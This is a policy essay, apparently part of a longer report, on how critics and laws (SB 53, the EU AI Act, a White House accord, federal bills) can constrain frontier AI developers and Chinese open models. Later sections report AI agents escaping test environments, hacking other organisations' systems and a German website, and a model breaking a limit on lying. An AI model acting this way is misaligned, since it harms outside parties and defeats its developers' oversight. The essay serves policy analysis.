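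### American companies that use Chinese models

Those businesses are often American. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China reported on three of them. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the details:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.
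- DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them would take six months, but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model of its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out.

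These companies are much easier to reach than Alibaba because they have American customers and press offices and have to answer letters from Congress. Campaigners against caged hens won many victories by pressing the businesses that bought the eggs, so pressing Airbnb might seem the obvious way to influence Alibaba.

Unlike a caterer that stops buying a farmer's eggs, Airbnb and DoorDash wouldn't reduce Alibaba's current income by switching models. Both told investigators that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. Alibaba would lose some prestige, though, and perhaps future income, since the House Homeland Security Committee says new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Companies that use Chinese models may therefore gain influence as the developers start charging them.

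Pressing adopters also does little to prevent catastrophe. A customer-service chatbot is unlikely to cause a pandemic, and the people critics fear most won't stop using a model because Airbnb stops using it. Dario Amodei made a similar point in the summer. Axios reported him saying that banning American companies from using Chinese open models would do little to stop hostile governments or criminals. Adopters are a better target for risks they share. A company whose agents handle customers' data has its own reasons to worry about those agents being hijacked, and critics can ask it to test a model before using it and to tell customers which model it runs. The chairmen proposed something similar, an "AI bill of materials" that would identify the models inside a product.

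### Criticism that serves a rivalry

Other proposals in the House report have less to do with safety. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) is subtitled "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that its 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and building an American open-weight alternative. These measures might make American businesses less dependent on China. But nobody could recall the American weights either, so people who fear misuse could have to worry about both Chinese and American models.

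The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill with the same double purpose of promoting American open models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones. When NIST released its tests of DeepSeek, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, because cheap open models compete with Claude, and it accuses Chinese developers of training their models on Claude's answers.

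None of this disproves the finding by Anthropic, Irregular and NIST that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at hacking for an open model. But a Chinese official who hears about safety mainly from people who want to beat China will probably discount what they say. Western critics will be more believable if they hold companies everywhere to one standard, as the Future of Life Institute did when it gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and France's Mistral in the same edition.

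### Whether pressing Western companies helps China

One version of Scott Alexander's argument about displacement concerned China. Grace restates it as the claim that pressure from safety advocates would mostly slow the United States, leaving people elsewhere to decide what happens to the world.

For this to happen, critics would have to slow all the leading American developers, because OpenAI and Google stand to gain first from a delay at Anthropic. The delay would also have to outlast the American lead, which was short by autumn 2026. NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems on hacking tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap between the same model and the best closed ones. Chinese regulators reportedly told a diplomat that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was three to six months behind. If Chinese developers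 kept their pace, a six-week delay across the American industry, the same length as the one Anthropic announced in November, would use up about a third of a four-month lead.

The House chairmen concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If they are right, a slower American industry would give Chinese developers less to copy, and the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. Anyone who believes both that China depends on copying and that an American delay would give it the lead has to explain how Chinese developers would overtake the companies they copy.

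A short lead can also be useful without racing. Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 and restricted access to people defending computer systems, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This gave defenders a head start before Anthropic's own tests, about five months later, showed GLM-5.3 producing working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.

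Grace objects to the word "we" in the claim that if "we" slow down, China will win, because it treats everyone worried about AI as if they were planning on behalf of the United States. Someone who thinks AI could kill everybody can also make that case to people in China, who have the same reason to listen. If America would restrain itself but for China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down, since it could expect America to agree. Grace had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia. Perhaps a hundred replied, and she found dealing with them much like dealing with Americans.

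She also argued that any rational government should fear losing power to machines it can't control. China has shown caution about a technology before, when it imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies.

In September 2026 events looked a little like her scenario. The U.S. and Chinese governments had just held their first dialogue on AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At the White House, Xi Jinping urged safeguards while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). By China's account of the talks, described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), China proposed continuing the dialogue and working together to prevent the misuse of AI. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News) reported that the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety.

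Xi's words are weaker evidence that he fears AI than they seem, because a country that is behind gains from a slowdown even if it thinks the technology is harmless. China's State Council has also called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which encourages developers to release models that can't be recalled. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. That could limit misuse abroad, but it might equally be meant to keep an advantage.

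The United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

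The talks show that China's government will discuss restraint, which partly supports Grace, but neither side has publicly agreed to slow down or to test models before releasing their weights. If a Chinese regulator delayed a model like GLM-5.3 because of its capabilities, that would be much better evidence of caution than another summit.

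## Rules for every developer as a way out of the choice

Meta planned for AI escaping human control once California law required it, and SpaceX promised to hire an outside auditor for xAI after talks with the White House. Neither company had done as much in response to critics. These cases support the view that critics should concentrate on governments. A law binds companies that don't care what critics think. It also protects careful developers from being displaced by less careful rivals, because those rivals have to take the same precautions.

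In the earlier two-company model, the total risk starts at 14%. If a law lowers both companies' risks by one point and slows them equally, the total falls to 13%, and the careful developer doesn't fall behind its rival. A law can instead set a minimum standard that the careful developer already meets. If that cuts the rival's risk from 20% to 15% and changes nothing else, the total falls to 12%, just as it would if critics had pressed the rival into making the same change.

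Katja Grace's games suggest how severe a penalty would have to be. In the plain arms race, a player does 9 units better by building than by passing, whatever the other player does, so an expected penalty above 9 would deter both. If building also carries a 50% chance of destroying everything, a player gains at most 4 by building, so a penalty slightly above 4 is enough. A government can therefore deter companies with a smaller penalty if they believe the technology is more dangerous.

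Many of the groups that criticise AI companies also want binding rules. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate with other organisations, including Encode, FAR.AI and the Future of Life Institute. They asked for safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that would leave states free to add stricter rules.

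### What California requires

California's *SB 53* (2025) was the first state law specifically about the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It took effect on January 1, 2026. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

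A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework. Only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

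A covered company can therefore no longer avoid criticism by promising nothing, as DeepSeek and Mistral have done in different ways. But the law sets no maximum level of risk, so a company still decides how strict its thresholds are. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, which gives critics three attorneys general to approach instead of one. But the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around the same basic elements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

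### What the European Union can do

The EU's AI Act gives officials more power to inspect a company. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market.

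The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, this is a far greater threat than a Californian penalty. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The European limit depends on turnover in the previous financial year, so on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion it would be about $138 million. Anthropic took in $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so from 2027 the limit will be at least $1 billion.

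The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, but the code is only one way to show compliance, and refusing it didn't exempt Meta from the Act.

### The White House accord

The American government has so far relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for all AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord has four layers:

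- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord contained no dates, but the administration agreed on some with the companies in early December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to have an internal team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none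 of the dated commitments requires the companies to publish what the auditors find.

The accord adds little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already let outside evaluators in. Meta and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, have to do more to meet it, so most of its pressure falls on the companies critics find hardest to influence. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of safety failures. Dario Amodei signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start".

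On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order supported by a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which the government has kept confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the president to publish the framework. Until he does, critics can't tell whether the government applies the same test to every company.

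### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals for binding federal rules that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
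|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Government safety standards, tested before internal or public use |
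| Threshold for blocking a model | The model is dangerous | The government has not approved it | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Other powers | | | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for a model's unintended actions |
| Status in early December 2026 | Revised version; no formal Republican backer | Announced December 3 | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what people who fear recursive self-improvement want. Hashim and colleagues think its rules on human oversight would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said in a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that the act would ensure that "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise".

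Which companies such laws cover depends on a second kind of threshold, the size of the developer. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. ArcaMax reported that it required public frameworks only from those above $500 million. Such limits spare small companies, but they would also exempt a small developer that trained a dangerous model before gaining many customers.

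Legislators responded quickly to criticism of that draft. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance as written, because it would have overridden many state AI laws. About seven weeks after the draft appeared, its sponsors introduced the first FRONTIER Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, that bill would have overridden a narrower set of new state laws, on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. By December, none of the three proposals overrode stronger state laws. Few developers have conceded as much to their critics in six months, although a legislator risks much less by changing a draft than a company does by delaying a product.

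The change may have reduced support for the bill. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the original version in July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with Trahan, had not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan said they were still talking.

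### Where rules still leave a choice

A duty to follow one's own framework falls hardest on the company that promised most, so it can discourage promises. In the earlier calculation, when critics also blame companies for silence, a company makes a promise if its chance of breaking it is below 50%. If a fine raises the penalty for breaking it from 8 units to 12, that threshold drops to 36%. SB 53 requires a company to publish something, but the company can make its promises vaguer to avoid a fine. xAI removed the numerical limits from its framework six months after the law took effect, though it may have had other reasons.

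Critics therefore still have to choose whose framework to criticize. They could press xAI or Meta to promise more, which would give an attorney general something to enforce. Or they could press Anthropic not to weaken its promises further, since legislators may treat the most detailed framework as a model for everyone. A law with minimum standards, such as the SAFE AI Act, would make this choice less important, because every company's framework would have to meet them.

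Somebody also has to notice when a company breaks a rule. In February 2026, Fortune reported that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability "high". The Midas Project argued that this rating triggered a requirement in OpenAI's framework for safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work alone for long periods, and it called the framework's wording ambiguous.

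The Midas Project made its case by comparing documents, much as critics had done when xAI broke its limit on lying in 2025. xAI could safely ignore them then, but a company covered by SB 53 now has to consider that the attorney general might read the complaint. The dispute also shows that a vague framework protects the company that wrote it, because the company can argue about what it meant. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. One of those choices is how to treat ambiguous promises. If the state always accepts the company's reading, other companies will have a reason to write ambiguously.

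Incident reports may miss some of the events critics worry about most. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident generally requires actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though it also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer. If agents break into another company's computers and nobody gets hurt, their developer might conclude it has nothing to report. The Great American AI Act draft didn't require actual harm, but it left out deception, one of the best early signs that a developer is losing control.

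Foreign developers can fall outside these laws even before anyone considers how to collect a fine in Hangzhou. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), using 37 billion parameters for each one. A common estimate allows six operations per parameter per token, so the training took about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

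That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. DeepSeek's later models may have used more, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. But a threshold based on computing power will tend to miss the developers that use it most efficiently. A European ban also couldn't recall weights people had already downloaded. To reach the Chinese developers fully, critics would need Beijing to set similar rules, which is one reason the talks between the United States and China matter to them.

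### The first investigations

The Commission's first major cases may involve the companies with the best safety grades. On December 4, 2026, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both how they contained and tested their models, according to The Next Web. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts such tests as research. If they are right, the law would cover a released product but not a more dangerous model still in the laboratory.

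Some critics may worry that these investigations punish honesty. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and it could now face a fine partly because it told people. A developer that has said nothing may have had no incidents or may have hidden them, but an investigator who starts from public admissions won't look into it either way. If such investigations become common, companies will disclose less.

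But the explanation doesn't fully fit. Meta had also disclosed its own model's escape, yet the reports about the Commission's plans didn't name Meta. And OpenAI hadn't been completely open. Its agents had hijacked a German website in May, and *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept this quiet. The Commission has a good reason to ask about that incident, whatever it thinks of companies that disclose their own incidents.

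Regulators could reduce the penalty for honesty by treating concealment as a separate and more serious violation and by sending the same questions to every large developer. Critics can help by asking the Commission to question xAI, Meta and Alibaba about their test environments too, which would put pressure on companies that don't answer letters from critics.

### Developers that ask for rules

In July 2026, more than 1,100 people inside AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were asking for the means to slow down, not yet for a limit, so the letter would have restricted their employers very little even if the government had agreed to everything in it. It still showed legislators that many of the people who build these systems want the option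 to slow down.

Amodei went further that November, proposing a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government block risky training, and it would make every developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days between models, a delay Anthropic has not adopted on its own.

A company can sincerely want rules that apply to every developer. In Grace's safety-or-suicide race, each player benefits from holding back only if the other does too, and a law gives each of them reason to expect that. But a company gives up nothing by asking for a law until the law passes, so one that doesn't want a law can ask for it too. Critics can learn more from what a company tells legislators in private.

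On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could stop a company from releasing or using a model only when there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

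In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Hashim, the editor of the newsletter Transformer, called the bill much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. The bill's requirement that a risk be imminent supports his argument. The danger that a model will help build an uncontrollable successor in a year could hardly count as imminent, and by the time it did, the government might be too late to act.

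Anthropic replied that the bill contained sensible proposals it had openly advocated since June. That reply fairly answers the charge of secrecy but not the charge of weakness. It also adds some credibility to Holly Elmore's allegation that Anthropic lobbies for less than it appears to support.

Amodei's November proposals were stronger in at least one important way, because they would let the government block training as well as release. Critics had attacked the leaked draft for weeks by then and may have influenced him, but he may also have become more worried for other reasons, such as METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. If the criticism did help, it was unusually valuable, because a safety-branded developer's position on a bill can affect what the law requires of every other developer.

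OpenAI, like Anthropic, has a mixed record. Its president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord and has been a major donor to Leading the Future, the committee that opposes AI regulation. Critics could ask the leaders of all the large American developers which of the three proposals they support, and check whether their lobbying and donations match their answers.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over its regulator and uses it for its own benefit. Established companies can, for example, ask for expensive rules that they can afford and new competitors can't. If this is what Anthropic wants, critics who support its proposals are helping it keep its lead. Yann LeCun made much the same accusation against the leading developers in 2023.

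High thresholds partly answer the objection that such rules favor established companies. SB 53's framework requirement doesn't apply to a new company until it has trained a very large model and earned more than $500 million in a year, and by then it can afford to write a framework. The objection applies more strongly to a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, because if the government takes months to approve each model, a company with models already on the market will suffer less than one waiting to release its first.

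Companies can also capture a regulator by making the rules too weak. Anthropic's draft is open to this complaint because it would have let developers pay their evaluators and would have displaced some state laws. Hashim's worry that rules will barely burden anyone needs a different remedy from Sacks's worry that they will burden competitors. A critic who accepts both complaints should want strict rules that apply only to the largest developers.

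The accord that Sacks praised has the same problem. According to Basu, he said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. But the accord also has its six signatories meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Mistral and younger American companies aren't part of it, so established companies will set standards without them. Capture is at least as likely when an industry regulates itself as when a public agency regulates it, and outsiders have fewer ways to object.

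### How long a law takes

Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, in February 2024. The governor vetoed it that September, and its successor, SB 53, didn't take effect until January 2026, nearly two years after Wiener started.

Congress is slower. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Irwin reported that the Senate was still on its August recess as news of rogue agents accumulated. After it returned, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

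Bills that haven't passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in June 2027, government evaluators might not start work until the end of 2028. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, which would help in an obvious crisis but less with a danger that nobody had tested for.

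Someone who expects dangerous systems within two years therefore can't rely on a new federal law alone. Pressure on companies isn't enough either, because the concessions they made fastest also required the least of them. So critics could ask companies now for changes that take only weeks, such as containing their test environments better, and ask legislators for measures that would require much more of companies. Officials can also act faster than Congress when they already have the power, as they did when export controls took Anthropic's models offline that summer.

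### Whether criticising companies helps to pass laws

Most of legislators' recent reasons to act have come from the conduct of particular companies. Jacobs defended the SAFE AI Act by pointing out that companies' own models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The organisations that wrote to the Senate in September cited the same incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. Bullock traces a change in the Trump administration's attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking abilities. Officials seem to have responded more to direct evidence of danger than to general arguments, but critics helped make some of that evidence public and explain it.

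Concessions by careful developers can also become a model for rules that apply to every developer. The day after Amodei promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and said that requiring them of every company would take legislation. By December, the SAFE AI Act proposed to put government evaluators inside the companies. SB 53 similarly turned the safety framework, which a few companies had adopted voluntarily, into a legal duty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that such frameworks should be the basis of regulation.

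One of the better arguments for pressing safety-branded developers is that a practice that already works at one large company is easier to defend in Congress, because its competitors can't plausibly call it impossible. In the displacement model, such a gain counts as spillover, and a law can spread the practice even to developers that would never have copied it. But legislators may also copy the practice's weaknesses. For example, companies wrote the first frameworks for themselves, and they still write their own under SB 53.

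Voluntary concessions can reduce the demand for a law as well. Sacks treated the White House accord as proof that the companies had taken responsibility, and Trump praised them for policing themselves. A legislator who doesn't want to vote on AI can now say that auditors are coming. Critics make that excuse more convincing when they celebrate such promises, and weaken it when they ask when the audits will finish and who will read them.

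Company campaigns and work on legislation also compete for time. A researcher who spends a month examining Grok's model card can't spend it commenting on a bill. But the two don't always need the same people or money. Political committees can fund candidates without reducing the number of people who can test models, and a test of Grok may later be useful in a hearing. The conflict is greater for a small group like The Midas Project, which has done both. It can reduce the conflict by choosing company campaigns that would also help a legislator or an attorney general, such as documenting a broken promise that SB 53 covers.
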